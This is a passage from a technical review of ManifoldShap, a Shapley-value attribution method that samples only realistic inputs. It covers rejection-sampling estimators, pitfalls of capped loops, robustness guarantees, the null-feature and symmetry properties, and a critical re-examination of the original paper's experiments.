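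We can avoid the problem in this example because the pairs are independent and Z tests each pair separately. We redraw each missing feature until its own pair passes and leave the other pairs alone. The hardest coalition then takes about 48 draws of single features instead of 6.7 million candidates. This shortcut is valid only if the groups of features are independent in the sampler and the test has a separate condition for each group.

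Another remedy is to add strongly correlated features to the coalition as a group and give each group a single attribution. If we always add both features of a pair at once, no candidate combines x's value for one with a random value for the other. At least 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of candidates then pass for every coalition, but we no longer learn how the credit divides within a pair.

Rejection sampling can be practical even with many features. Taufiq and colleagues used it with 100, 200 and 500 normally distributed features that had a pairwise correlation of 0.9, and designed Z to hold 99.9% of the data. Each feature is then the sum of a common level, which varies between rows, and a small amount of individual noise. A marginal draw takes all the missing features from the same row, so they are consistent with one another. The only likely mismatch is between that row's common level and that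 of the explained input.

The hardest coalition size here is half of the features. At that size, with the exact mass set, I estimate that about 26% of candidates would pass with 100 features and 17% with 500. The ten pairs have only 20 features, but a candidate can fail on any one of the pairs.

### Estimating the value function as a ratio

We can also estimate v(S) from a fixed number of candidates without a redraw loop. Taufiq and colleagues show that

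$$v(S) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\,\mathbf{1}(X \in Z) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]}{\Pr\bigl(X \in Z \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr)}$$

where **1**(X ∈ Z) equals 1 if X is in Z and 0 otherwise. This follows from the restricted density, because averaging f over p_Z means integrating over Z and dividing by a(S). If y₁, …, y_n are completed candidates and g is the test's result for each, the estimate is

$$\hat v(S) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(y_k)\,g(y_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} g(y_k)}$$

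With a yes-or-no test, g is 1 or 0, so the formula is the mean output of the accepted candidates. This mean is unbiased provided at least one candidate passes, although a ratio of two random sums is usually biased. Given which candidates passed, each of those is an independent draw from the restricted distribution, so their mean output has expectation v(S).

If no candidates pass, the ratio is 0/0. At an acceptance rate of 0.208, this happens in about 10% of batches of 10 candidates and about 1% of batches of 20.

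Taufiq and colleagues argue that, apart from training the test, estimating this value function costs no more than computing interventional averages. This is true for a fixed number of candidates, but not for a fixed precision. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives an approximate variance for ratios of this kind. With a yes-or-no test, it becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat v) \approx \frac{\sigma_Z^2}{n\,a(S)}$$

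where σ_Z² is the variance of the model's output over the restricted distribution. A batch of n candidates is therefore worth n·a(S) accepted draws. At an acceptance rate of 1%, it takes 100 candidates to get the precision of one accepted draw, just as in the redraw loop.

The ratio is more convenient for methods such as KernelSHAP, which estimate v for each coalition before combining the results. The loop is better suited to random orderings, where one accepted input per coalition is enough.

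### The trouble with soft scores

Taufiq and colleagues also allow g to be a trained classifier's score, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1, for whether an input is in Z. The estimate of v is then a weighted average of all the outputs, so inputs outside Z can still affect it. Suppose a classifier gives every input inside the running example's ellipse a score of 0.95 and every input outside it a score of 0.05. It classifies every input correctly, but even with unlimited candidates the estimate of v({2}) is 0.795 instead of 0.901.

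The inputs outside Z matter most for the coalitions where rejection is most necessary. This table gives their share of the total weight with the same scores:

| Acceptance rate | Share of weight outside Z |
|---|---|
| 0.415 | 7% |
| 0.208 | 17% |
| 0.01 | 84% |

At an acceptance rate of 1%, there are so many unrealistic inputs that they determine most of the result, even if each has a score of only 0.05. Z is meant to keep the model's behaviour on such inputs out of the attributions.

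Soft scores also bias the estimate when n is small. If n is 1, the score cancels and the ratio is the model's output on an untested candidate, so its expectation is the unrestricted value, 0. With ten candidates, the average estimate is 0.762, below its limit of 0.795. We therefore can't use soft scores in a permutation loop that draws only one candidate per coalition.

We can accept a candidate only if its score reaches a cutoff chosen on held-out rows. This is simpler than von Neumann's general method, which accepts each candidate with a probability equal to its score. His method would remove the finite-sample bias, but it would still accept some unrealistic candidates.

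### Training a surrogate for the restricted values

If we have many inputs to explain, we can train a network to predict v(S) from the coalition's values, which avoids redrawing for each new input. To make each training example, Taufiq and colleagues take a coalition's values from the data, use the redraw loop to produce an accepted input, and run the original model on it. The network learns to predict this output from the coalition's values alone. The best prediction under squared error is the mean output over accepted inputs, which is the restricted v(S).

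Frye and colleagues train a surrogate for the conditional value function. It can learn from complete real rows because a real row is already a draw from the conditional distribution given any of its own values. Here, most real rows are not draws from the restricted distribution, so each training example requires its own redraw loop. The surrogate saves time only if we use it often enough to make up for the time these loops take.

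Frye and colleagues say in their abstract that learning the value function directly offers performance and stability "at the cost of flexibility". Here, we have to retrain the surrogate if the model or Z changes. Taufiq and colleagues' own objection to conditional surrogates, that they are harder to train than the original model, also applies to this one. A network can also give a smooth, plausible answer for coalitions that were rarely in its training data because their acceptance rates were so low.

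### Separate draws make the estimate noisier

The two loops in the algorithm use separate draws, which adds variance even when nothing gets rejected. In the running example with marginal sampling and no test, feature 2's contribution has a variance of 1 per sample, compared with 0 when both inputs share a row.

With the 99% ellipse, each feature's contribution has a variance of about 0.82 per sample. About 0.20 of this comes from the choice of ordering and the rest from the draws.

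Giving both loops the same list of random rows can reduce this noise without biasing the estimate. Each loop goes through the list in order and stops at the first row that makes its own spliced input realistic. Each loop on its own is still an ordinary redraw loop, so its result has the correct distribution. If the first row passes both tests, the two inputs differ only in feature i, as in the 2010 algorithm.

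In the running example, this lowers the variance for feature 2 from 0.82 to about 0.71. The gain is small because the two loops stop at different rows more than half the time when feature 2 joins first. The gain should be larger when most candidates pass. The method requires both loops to draw from the same distribution, so it works for marginal sampling but not for causal models in which setting feature i changes other features.

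### Shortcuts that change the answer

Some other changes to the loops look harmless but make the procedure estimate something else. These are the results for the running example with an unlimited number of samples:

| Procedure | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct algorithm | 1.55 | 0.45 | 2.00 |
| One shared row must pass both tests | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| New ordering after any failure | 1.40 | 0.60 | 2.00 |
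| Sample dropped after three failures in a loop | 1.45 | 0.55 | 2.00 |
| Third candidate kept even if it fails | 1.70 | 0.30 | 2.00 |

One shortcut is to keep the shared row of the 2010 algorithm and redraw it until both spliced inputs lie in Z. This removes the extra noise and gives the null feature zero credit, but it changes the distribution of each input because every row must also pass a second test unrelated to the coalition being evaluated.

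The value of the empty coalition should be 0, the average of feature 1 over realistic inputs. But when feature 1 is about to join, a row passes only if its value for feature 2 is also realistic beside x₁ = 2. Such rows have a high value for feature 2 and therefore usually a high value for feature 1, so the average is 1.21. When feature 2 is about to join, the average for the same coalition is about 0.90. There is no longer a single value function, and the attributions do not add up to the difference between the prediction and the average over realistic inputs.

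Accepting a walk only if all its spliced inputs pass has the same fault, but it is harder to notice. The contributions in each walk still sum to f(x) − f(y), where y is the starting row, so on average they sum to f(x) minus the average output of the accepted starting rows. The error appears only if we compare that average output with the model's mean output over all realistic rows. In the running example, it is about 1.05 instead of 0.

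Programmers often cap the number of tries so that the rejection loop cannot run forever. If the program discards the sample when it reaches the cap and moves on to another ordering, coalitions with low acceptance rates appear too rarely in the average, so the coalitions no longer have Shapley's weights. The accepted inputs for each coalition still have the right distribution, because the number of tries is independent of the accepted input.

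In the running example, a loop capped at three tries succeeds 80% of the time when feature 2 is fixed and 50% of the time when feature 1 is fixed. The ordering in which feature 2 joins first is therefore overrepresented, which raises its attribution from 0.45 to 0.55. With a cap of ten tries, the attribution is 0.47. Drawing a new ordering after any failure is the same mistake, because it is equivalent to capping the loop at one try.

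For the ten pairs, a cap of 1,000 tries would almost always discard the coalition that fixes the first feature of every pair. The attributions would then come mainly from coalitions that are nearly empty, nearly full or made up mostly of complete pairs. The batch version of the ratio estimator has the same problem if we skip every coalition with no accepted candidates.

Keeping the last candidate when the loop reaches its cap preserves the weights but brings back unrealistic inputs. With a cap of three tries, a fifth of the draws for v({2}) fall outside the ellipse, and v({2}) drops from 0.90 to 0.59.

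A cap on the number of tries is still useful for detecting when the acceptance rate is too low. Suppose we are willing to handle rates down to 0.1%. At that rate, the chance of needing more than 13,900 tries is less than one in a million, so reaching this limit is strong evidence that the true rate is lower. The program should then stop and report the coalition instead of returning attributions for that input. We can then enlarge Z, group some features or use another value function, but each of these changes what the attributions mean, so we have to say which we chose.

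### Finite data sets and the explained input's own row

If the marginal sampler draws from a data set, the candidates are limited to its rows. For a difficult coalition, every row may fail even though the true acceptance rate is above zero. With a few thousand rows, we can test them all for the coalition and choose at random among those that pass. This produces the same distribution as the redraw loop, always finishes, and gives us the number of acceptable rows.

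These rows should not include the explained input x, because splicing x with itself gives x, which always passes. If no other row in a data set of 1,000 passed, the loop would run for about 1,000 tries and then return x. The estimate of v(S) would then be f(x), as if the coalition fully accounted for the prediction, when we have no information about it.

Even without x, a coalition with only one or two acceptable rows gives an unreliable average. The redraw loop can return the same row hundreds of times, so a small standard error across samples doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. Fixing this requires more background data or a sampler that can produce new values; more orderings won't help.

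### What to log

For each coalition, the program should record how many candidates it drew and how many it accepted. With many features, most coalitions appear only once, so a summary by coalition size and a list of the coalitions that took the most tries are more useful. An overall acceptance rate is not enough, because a few coalitions that almost never produce an acceptable input can go unnoticed among thousands of easy ones.

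We should also log every loop that reached the cap and the number of explained inputs that received no attribution as a result. These inputs are likely to have unusual combinations of values, so a summary of the remaining inputs does not represent the whole data set. If the candidates come from a data set, we should log how many different rows were accepted for each coalition size.

For the ratio estimator with a yes-or-no test, the number of accepted candidates shows how much information we have. With soft scores, it is common to report the effective sample size, which Owen defines as

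$$n_e = \frac{\bigl(\sum_k w_k\bigr)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

where w_k is the weight of candidate k. This can be misleading here. With 100 candidates, feature 1 fixed, and scores of 0.95 and 0.05, about 21 candidates lie in Z but the effective sample size is about 30. The extra nine come from unrealistic inputs, so we should log the share of the weight outside Z as well.

We should compare the sum of the attributions with f(x) minus the model's mean output on held-out rows in Z. A difference larger than sampling error points to a fault such as the shared-row shortcut. But three of the four faulty procedures in the table also give the correct sum, so we should test new code on the running example too. With 10,000 orderings, the standard error is about 0.009, so correct code should give feature 2 an attribution between 0.43 and 0.47 about 97% of the time. The acceptance rates should be close to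 0.415 and 0.208.

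## What the restriction guarantees and what it gives up

Rejection sampling runs the model only on inputs inside Z, so changing the model elsewhere can't change the attributions. Taufiq and colleagues prove a more general result that also covers small changes inside Z. Suppose two models f₁ and f₂ differ by at most δ at every input in Z and by any amount outside it. Their restricted value functions v₁ and v₂ then differ by at most δ for every coalition S. The proof is short, because both values are averages over the same restricted distribution p_Z:

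$$|v_1(S) - v_2(S)| = \bigl|\mathbb{E}_{p_Z}[f_1(X) - f_2(X)]\bigr| \le \mathbb{E}_{p_Z}\bigl|f_1(X) - f_2(X)\bigr| \le \delta$$

A marginal contribution therefore changes by at most 2δ, and so does an attribution, which is a weighted average of marginal contributions.

The running example shows that this limit can't be lowered. The model is f(x) = x₁ and the explained input is (2, 1.5). Suppose we add δ to the output whenever feature 1 is exactly 2 and subtract δ otherwise. That raises v by δ for the coalitions that include feature 1 and lowers it by δ for the others, so feature 1's attribution rises from 1.55 to 1.55 + 2δ.

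The same bound holds for estimates if both runs use the same accepted inputs, but not if we weight candidates by a classifier's soft scores. In the earlier example, inputs outside Z had 84% of the weight, so adding K to the model's output on those inputs would change the estimate of v by 0.84K.

The theorem also doesn't limit the effect of large model changes inside Z, even in parts of Z with little data. Among real cases with feature 2 equal to 1.5, only 4% have feature 1 between 0.20 and 0.60, but 35% of the accepted draws for v({2}) do, because the candidates come from the marginal distribution. Someone could therefore manipulate v({2}) by changing the model there, with little effect on the model's accuracy.

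Stable attributions may also reveal little about the model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it narrows the plausible models to a less complex set than the prediction alone does. The paper proves that SHAP attributions are informative for decision trees of small depth but not for decision trees in general. Restricting the inputs to Z doesn't limit how complicated the model can be on Z.

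### The density-weighted definition

An earlier definition of robustness, from *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, weights the difference between the models by the data density p. If

$$|f_1(x) - f_2(x)|\,p(x) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x,$$

then v may change by at most Tδ, for some constant T. The value function proposed in the same paper multiplies the output by the density, so it meets this definition with T = 1.

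If Z is the set of points where the density is above ε, ManifoldShap meets the robustness condition with T = 1/ε. The models differ by at most δ/ε on Z, so v changes by at most δ/ε. In the running example, the 99% mass set has ε = 0.00365, so T is 274.

The constant is large because the condition allows the models to differ greatly where data are rare. The density at the edge of that mass set is 100 times lower than at the centre, so the models may differ by 100 times as much there. With fifty independent standard normal features, the ratio of the density at the centre to the density at the edge is about 3 × 10¹⁶.

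Taufiq and colleagues therefore use a separate definition, in which the models must be close inside a region but may differ by any amount outside it. ManifoldShap satisfies this definition with T = 1 on Z and on any larger region. The density-weighted value function does not, because changing the model by K/p(x) outside Z changes the product of output and density by K, however rare the input is.

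Yeh and colleagues prove with a counterexample that conditional values fail the density-weighted definition. They use two independent standard normal features, the model f(x) = x₁, and the explained input (0, t), where t is far out in the tail. A second model adds C to the output whenever feature 2 equals t. The density at such inputs is tiny, but v({2}) rises from 0 to C. The prediction for the explained input also rises by C, however, and attributions that sum to the prediction minus an average have to reflect that increase. ManifoldShap avoids this counterexample by requiring the explained input to be in Z, where the density is above ε.

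### Do conditional values lack the guarantee?

Taufiq and colleagues claim that marginal, conditional and unrestricted interventional values all lack robustness on any region that leaves out some of the data. Their proof adds K to the model's output everywhere outside Z and considers the empty coalition. For all three value functions, v(∅) is the model's average output, which rises by

$$K \cdot \Pr(X \notin Z)$$

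Since K can be as large as we like, no finite constant T works.

The proof is correct, but the resulting change is often small. If Z holds 99.9% of the data, v(∅) rises by K/1000. A predicted probability can't change by more than 1, so for a classifier v(∅) changes by at most 0.001, and the empty coalition has weight only 1/d in each attribution. The change is also reasonable, because one real case in a thousand lies outside Z and the average output should include those cases.

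Conditional values have a guarantee on a larger region. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves that these values change by at most δ if the models differ by at most δ wherever data can occur. For normally distributed features, however, that region is the whole space, including inputs as improbable as (2, −1).

To see how much conditional values can change when the models agree only on Z, we have to look at other coalitions. Lin and colleagues give a bound for this. Let Q be the share of completed inputs for coalition S that lie in Z, and suppose the models' outputs are always between −B and B. Then

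$$|v_1(S) - v_2(S)| \le \delta Q + 2B(1 - Q)$$

For restricted values, Q is always 1. For marginal values, it is the acceptance rate. For conditional values, Q averages Pr(X ∈ Z) over real explained inputs, but it can be much lower for a particular input. This table shows what happens in the running example when we add K to the model's output outside the 99% mass set:

| Change in | Marginal, x = (2, 1.5) | Conditional, x = (2, 1.5) | Conditional, x = (2.7, 3) |
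|---|---|---|---|
| v(∅) | 0.01K | 0.01K | 0.01K |
| v({1}) | 0.79K | 0.02K | 0.17K |
| v({2}) | 0.59K | 0.01K | 0.65K |
| v({1, 2}) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 2's attribution | −0.11K | −0.01K | 0.24K |

All the restricted values stay the same. For the usual explained input, the conditional values are almost as stable. The input (2.7, 3) is also in Z, but it is close to the edge, and only 1.1% of real cases have a lower density. Of the real cases with the same value for feature 2, 65% are outside Z, so the conditional attributions for this input depend heavily on the model's output outside Z. The missing guarantee therefore matters mainly for unusual explained inputs.

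### The closest distribution to the interventional one

Many value functions would be robust on Z, such as those that fill in the missing features from a distribution that only produces points in Z. Taufiq and colleagues justify their choice by measuring the total variation distance between each such distribution and the interventional one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

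The argument has three steps:

1. If a value function averages the model's output over some distribution, robustness on Z requires that distribution to give zero probability to inputs outside Z. Otherwise, adding a large enough K to the output there would change v by any amount.
2. The interventional distribution gives inputs outside Z a probability of 1 − a(S), where a(S) is the acceptance rate. A distribution that gives them zero probability is therefore at a distance of at least 1 − a(S).
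3. The restricted distribution is at exactly this distance, because it removes the inputs outside Z and scales up the rest in proportion.

So no robust distribution is closer than the restricted one, but any distribution on Z is equally close if its density is at least the interventional density everywhere in Z. In the running example, the acceptance rate for v({2}) is 0.415, so we could keep the interventional density of the accepted values and place the remaining 0.585 of the probability anywhere in the accepted range. Placing it at the bottom gives v({2}) = 0.49, and placing it at the top gives 1.84. The restricted distribution gives 0.90, which is farther from the unrestricted value of 0 than 0.49 is.

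Another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, does single out the restricted distribution. If p is the interventional distribution and q is any distribution on Z, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_Z) + \ln\frac{1}{a(S)}$$

which is smallest only when q = p_Z. This is a better argument for simply discarding the rejected candidates. It is still not a theorem like Shapley's, which derives a unique rule from a list of desirable properties. Sarpong and Commey list such a theorem for attributions restricted to the data manifold as an open problem.

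### The attributions have a different baseline

The value of the empty coalition is the model's average output over real inputs in Z, so the attributions satisfy

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X \in Z]$$

Ordinary attributions instead use the average prediction over all the data as their baseline. Both averages are 0 in the running example, and for a predicted probability they differ by at most the share of data outside Z. The difference can be large when rare inputs have extreme predictions. If an insurer's model predicts claims averaging £500 for the 99% of customers in Z and £50,000 for the rest, the overall average is £995 but the restricted baseline is £500.

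The baseline also changes with Z, so attributions computed with different regions may not have the same total. A report should give the baseline along with the attributions.

### Null features can receive credit

In the running example, feature 2 receives an attribution of 0.45 although the model never uses it, because fixing it changes which values of feature 1 pass the test.

Taufiq and colleagues prove that a null feature always receives zero under three conditions:

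- The missing features come from their marginal distribution.
- Z is a product of separate sets, one for each feature, such as a range for age and a range for income.
- The null feature's values always lie in its own set.

Under these conditions, the null feature never affects whether a candidate passes, so fixing it changes neither the model's output nor the distribution of the accepted inputs.

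The third condition is easy to overlook. Suppose Z in the running example requires only that feature 2 be positive. When both features are missing, the test rejects rows with a negative feature 2, and feature 1 averages 0.72 over the remaining rows. When we fix feature 2 at 1.5, every row passes and feature 1 averages 0. Feature 2 therefore receives −0.36, even though Z is a product of two ranges.

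The second condition is more serious because it rules out the kind of test we need for correlated features. Checking each feature against its own range can't reject (2, −1) if 2 and −1 are both ordinary values. A test that rejects this input has to compare the two features, so either one can receive credit from the test.

This is a loss compared with marginal attributions, which always give null features zero. In this respect, restricted attributions resemble conditional ones.

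Taufiq and colleagues defend the loss with a second model, h, which equals f inside Z and 0 outside:

$$h(x) = f(x)\,\mathbf{1}(x \in Z)$$

The two models, f and h, agree everywhere on Z, but h depends on feature 2 because whether an input is in Z depends on feature 2. The argument is that if only behaviour on Z matters, we can't tell f and h apart, so giving feature 2 zero credit would be misleading.

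For some regions, a stronger version of this argument shows that the loss is unavoidable. Suppose Z consists of two separate clusters, one where both features are low and one where both are high, with half the data in each. One model returns 1 if feature 1 is high and 0 otherwise, and another does the same with feature 2. The models agree everywhere on Z, so a method that evaluates them only on Z must give them the same attributions. If null features always received zero, both attributions would have to be zero, because each feature is null in one of the models. But for an input in the high cluster, the attributions should sum to 1/2, the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

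The defence is less convincing for the running example, where no function of feature 2 alone matches x₁ throughout the ellipse. A method could also give feature 2 zero credit for both f and h without breaking the null-feature rule, which doesn't require a nonzero attribution for every feature a model uses. And someone who can see the formula f(x) = x₁ has good reason to say the model doesn't use feature 2.

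### Symmetry depends on the test

If a model treats two features identically and they have equal values in the explained input, they should receive equal attributions. Taufiq and colleagues prove this equality for marginal sampling when the data density and Z are also symmetric in the two features. Conditional and marginal attributions already need the symmetric density, so the restriction adds only the condition on Z. A density set meets the condition on Z automatically if the density is symmetric and we know it exactly, but a learned test may not.

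For example, suppose the features are independent and standard normal, the model adds them, and the explained input is (1, 1). Without a restriction, each feature receives an attribution of 1. If a badly trained test rejects every input with a negative feature 1, then feature 1 receives 0.20 and feature 2 still receives 1. Swapping the two columns and retraining the test is a simple way to detect a problem like this.

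Linearity needs no such condition, provided we use the same Z for all the models being combined.

### How the size of Z affects the attributions

If Z covers everything, the attributions are the ordinary interventional ones, and the robustness theorem requires the two models to be close everywhere. A smaller Z requires agreement over a smaller region, but it moves the attributions further from the interventional ones. These are the results for feature 2 in the running example with marginal sampling:

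| Share of data in Z | Accepted values of feature 1 | v({2}) | Feature 2's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.68 to 2.02 | 1.17 | 0.58 |
| 99% | 0.20 to 2.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 99.9% | −0.13 to 2.83 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 99.99% | −0.40 to 3.10 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Everything | Any | 0 | 0 |

The attribution of feature 2, the null feature, falls slowly as Z grows. It is still 14% of the total when Z leaves out only one real case in 10,000. Expanding Z from 99% to 99.9% of real cases changes the attribution by more than a fifth, so it is worth computing the attributions for several sizes of Z.

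At the other extreme, Z can be very thin because the features are strongly related. Fixing some features then nearly determines the others, so the accepted values are close to those from the conditional distribution. With a correlation of 0.99 instead of 0.9, v({2}) is 1.42 for the 99% mass set and 1.49 for the conditional distribution. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge this as a failure mode, because the attributions then follow correlations much as conditional ones do.

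The two methods can still disagree on a thin Z if the coalition leaves several separate possibilities. Suppose a missing feature must be close to either 0 or 10. The two values are equally common in the data as a whole, but 0 is nine times as common as 10 among cases that share the coalition's values. The conditional mean is then about 1, but the restricted mean is about 5, because the test accepts both values however common each is given the coalition.

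If the data lie exactly on a curve or surface, the restricted value function may be undefined, because continuous marginal draws would almost never land there and the acceptance rate would be zero. Widening Z slightly solves this, but the attributions may then depend on the model's output just off the curve or surface, where there are no data.

### Replacing the estimated region with exact rules

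The robustness theorem applies to the region the program uses, which may include unrealistic inputs. Sarpong and Commey note that methods of this kind rely on an additional model whose faithfulness is in question. If a share b of the accepted inputs for a coalition is unrealistic, adding K to the model's output on unrealistic inputs changes that coalition's value v by bK.

Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) tested this weakness in *RelShap* with data in which a person's age determines their life stage. ManifoldShap's estimated region still let impossible combinations through in 5.1% of coalitions. This does not contradict the theorem, because those combinations were inside the estimated Z.

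Lee and colleagues' alternative, RelShap, takes exact rules from the structure of a database, the query that produced the table, or the data. If the coalition fixes age at 35, the program sets life stage to "middle" instead of drawing values until one fits. Fixing age alone then gives the same completed inputs as fixing both age and life stage, so the program can evaluate them once and reuse the result. The rules are designed to work with any distribution for the missing features, so we could also combine them with a density test.

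Exact rules can't replace that test entirely, because an input such as (2, −1) is very unlikely but breaks no rule. The rules may also be wrong if the program infers them from a small data set. For example, if every 40-year-old in the data happens to be married, the program may treat that as a rule and exclude real people who are 40 and single.

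## What the experiments show

Almost all the published evidence on ManifoldShap comes from the 2023 paper that introduced it. Taufiq and colleagues explained known formulas instead of trained models, so they knew which features should receive credit. In most tests, they changed a function's output outside a realistic region and explained 500 points with each value function. They judged each attribution by how close it was to the interventional attribution of the original function.

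By this standard, interventional attributions have no error until the function changes. Any credit for a null feature counts as an error, which puts conditional attributions at a disadvantage from the start, even though someone auditing a model for proxies would want some of that credit.

The paper mostly reports which feature has the largest attribution, and this hides many differences. In the running example, the null feature gets 23% of the total from ManifoldShap with the 99% region and 34% from conditional attributions. Both would count as correct because feature 1 still has the largest attribution. When the paper measures the size of errors, it first rescales each set of attributions so that their absolute values sum to 1, which removes any error in the overall scale.

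### Two correlated features

The main synthetic test resembles the running example. Both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.85, and feature 1 causes feature 2. The original function returns feature 1. An autoencoder estimates the region that holds 99.9% of the data. Outside that region, the changed function adds five times feature 2 to the output.

We can check the results by calculation. For the original function, feature 2's attribution is v({2})/2 and feature 1's is x₁ − v({2})/2. Feature 2 therefore ranks first whenever x₁ lies between 0 and v({2}). The same rule holds almost exactly for the changed function. This table compares the reported share of points where feature 2 came first with the share we would expect if the region were the exact 99.9% mass set:

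| Value function | Original, reported | Original, expected | Changed, reported | Changed, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0% | 0% | over 50% | 34% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | 6% | about 10% | 6% |
| Conditional | over 30% | 32% | above ManifoldShap | 33% |

The density-weighted method ranked feature 2 first for about 20% of points with the original function. With the changed function, it did so for more points than ManifoldShap did.

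The calculation supports the paper's main comparison. With the original function, ManifoldShap makes a few mistakes that interventional attributions avoid, but it makes far fewer than they do once the function changes. Conditional attributions hardly respond to the change, and they rank the features wrongly in both versions because of the correlation.

Two of the reported figures differ from their expected values, and the paper discusses neither discrepancy. The robustness theorem implies that ManifoldShap's attributions would stay exactly the same if ManifoldShap used the same region that defines the change. With 500 points, a rise from 4% to about 10% is too large to be due to chance. The two regions may have differed slightly, or the estimate may have used soft scores, which let some weight fall outside Z. The interventional figure is also well above the expected 34%, so the estimated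 region or the sampler probably differed from the exact one.

One real case in a thousand lies outside the exact region, where the changed function differs greatly from the original. Averaged over all real cases, the changed function's squared error is about 0.2, a fifth of the variance of the outcome. Taufiq and colleagues say the two functions are impossible to distinguish on the data manifold, because both have a mean squared error of 0 on test data. But a test set of 500 points has a 61% chance of containing no case outside the exact region, so a small test could easily miss a difference that a large one would detect.

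A second test used features with a correlation of 0.9 and a classifier that returns 1 when feature 1 exceeds 0.5. Before the classifier was changed, conditional attributions ranked feature 2 first for roughly 25% of points. The changed versions still had at least 99.5% accuracy. After the largest change, interventional attributions had the largest errors, while ManifoldShap's rescaled errors mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The paper concludes that conditional attributions, like ManifoldShap's, are less sensitive to such changes than interventional or density-weighted ones. This fits the earlier calculation that conditional values are nearly stable for typical inputs, even though they lack the formal guarantee.

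### Two real data sets

The real-data tests used COMPAS, which has 52 features for 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, and Communities and Crime, which has 128 features for communities across the United States. Taufiq and colleagues again wrote the models by hand. The models used only the sensitive feature on realistic inputs but behaved differently on unrealistic ones. The sensitive feature was race for the defendants and the percentage of white residents for the communities. They also added two columns that were strongly correlated with the sensitive feature but did not affect the models' output on realistic inputs.

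The experiments computed attributions for 500 held-out rows from each data set. Under the interventional, conditional and density-weighted choices, an added column ranked first more often than the sensitive feature. Under ManifoldShap, the sensitive feature ranked first for most rows and an added column never did. For the remaining rows, the top feature must have been one the model didn't use.

ManifoldShap's success here follows largely from the experiment's design. According to the paper's definitions, the same region Z determines where the model's behaviour changes and where ManifoldShap may evaluate it, so with a strict yes-or-no test the change can't affect its attributions. The experiment shows how badly the other value functions can mislead, and it usefully checks the code. It doesn't test what happens when an auditor has to estimate Z without knowing where the model's behaviour changes,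 as auditors must in practice. To test that, one would change the model using one estimate of Z and compute the attributions using another, fitted to separate data.

ManifoldShap gave the added columns exactly zero credit, which the paper presents as a success because the model ignores them on realistic inputs. But a feature the model ignores can still receive credit if the test for realistic inputs depends on it. The added columns were so closely tied to race that some combinations of them with race never occur in the data, and a test that rejected those combinations would have given the columns some credit. The zeros therefore suggest that the test ignored the added columns and accepted those combinations.

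### From 50 to 500 features

The paper mentions the rejection sampler in only one experiment, which uses 100, 200 and 500 features with pairwise correlations of 0.9. The function returns feature 1 inside an estimated 99.9% region and adds ten times feature 2 outside it. Interventional attributions ranked feature 2 first for more than 90% of points. ManifoldShap ranked feature 1 first for more than 80% of points at all three sizes, while the conditional and density-weighted methods did so for less than half.

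This is the best evidence that the redraw loop can work with hundreds of features. It is also a favourable case, because even the hardest coalitions have an estimated acceptance rate of at least about 17%. The earlier example of ten independent pairs would be a much harder test. The paper doesn't report acceptance rates, running times or the number of orderings, so we can't compare how much computation this method and others need. Taufiq and colleagues published code with instructions for most of their experiments, but the instructions list no script for this one.

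The paper also understates how much the change affects real cases. It puts the mean squared error at around 0.001, but adding ten times feature 2 to one case in a thousand gives about 10² × 0.001, or 0.1, since feature 2 has variance 1.

The result for conditional attributions is more doubtful. Taufiq and colleagues say it arises because conditional attributions divide the credit among a growing number of correlated features. But they estimated these attributions with a surrogate network, and the exact conditional values behave quite differently. Given a coalition of other features, the best guess for feature 1 is close to the coalition's average. Feature 1's attribution is therefore roughly its difference from the average of the other features. This difference has a standard deviation of 0.32. The credit for the common level is split among all the other features, so with 100 features each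 of their attributions has a standard deviation of only about 0.016.

By this calculation, which ignores the small effect of the changed region, exact conditional attributions would rank feature 1 first for about 90% of points with 100 features and 97% with 500. The reported share was below half and fell as features were added. The most likely reason is error in the surrogate. The experiment is therefore a reason for caution about using surrogates with many features, but it is not evidence against the conditional value function.

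A related test with 50 features examined errors in the density estimate. Taufiq and colleagues trained the autoencoder for different lengths of time and recorded how often each method put feature 1 first:

| Training of the autoencoder | Squared error of the density | ManifoldShap | Density-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs | 395.1 | 79.9% | 17.5% |
| 50 epochs | 220.0 | 78.5% | 15.0% |
| 200 epochs | 63.7 | 80.2% | 10.0% |
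| Exact density | 0 | 81.0% | 13.1% |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. ManifoldShap's results vary by 2.5 percentage points, which is within the sampling error for 500 points. The small variation makes sense because the method uses the density only to decide whether an input is above or below the threshold. But if the changed function used the same estimated region as ManifoldShap, an error in the region would affect both in the same way and do little harm. The paper doesn't say whether they used the same region.

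The density-weighted method did badly even with the exact density, and slightly better with the worst density estimate. Its poor performance in this test therefore comes from the function it explains, not the quality of the density estimate.

Another experiment isolates that problem with the earlier example, exp(x₁²/2). As the formula implies, the density-weighted method ranked feature 2 first for every point, while ManifoldShap ranked feature 1 first for over 98% of points. The exact interventional attributions don't exist for this function, but estimates from any finite sample give feature 2 an attribution of zero, so the ranking is still meaningful.

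### Strong correlations and small regions

The less favourable results come from two experiments in which the function always returns feature 1 and nothing changes outside Z. Feature 2 should therefore receive zero attribution by the paper's standard.

In the first experiment, the correlation between two normal features rises from 0 to 0.99, and Z is a density set that holds about 99% of the data. Conditional and interventional attributions agree when the features are independent. As the correlation rises, conditional attributions for feature 2 spread out quickly around zero, and ManifoldShap's spread out more slowly. At 0.99 the two are very similar, which is how ManifoldShap fails when Z is thin. It therefore loses its advantage in causal accuracy when correlations are strong, which is also when unrealistic splices are most common and a restriction seems most necessary.

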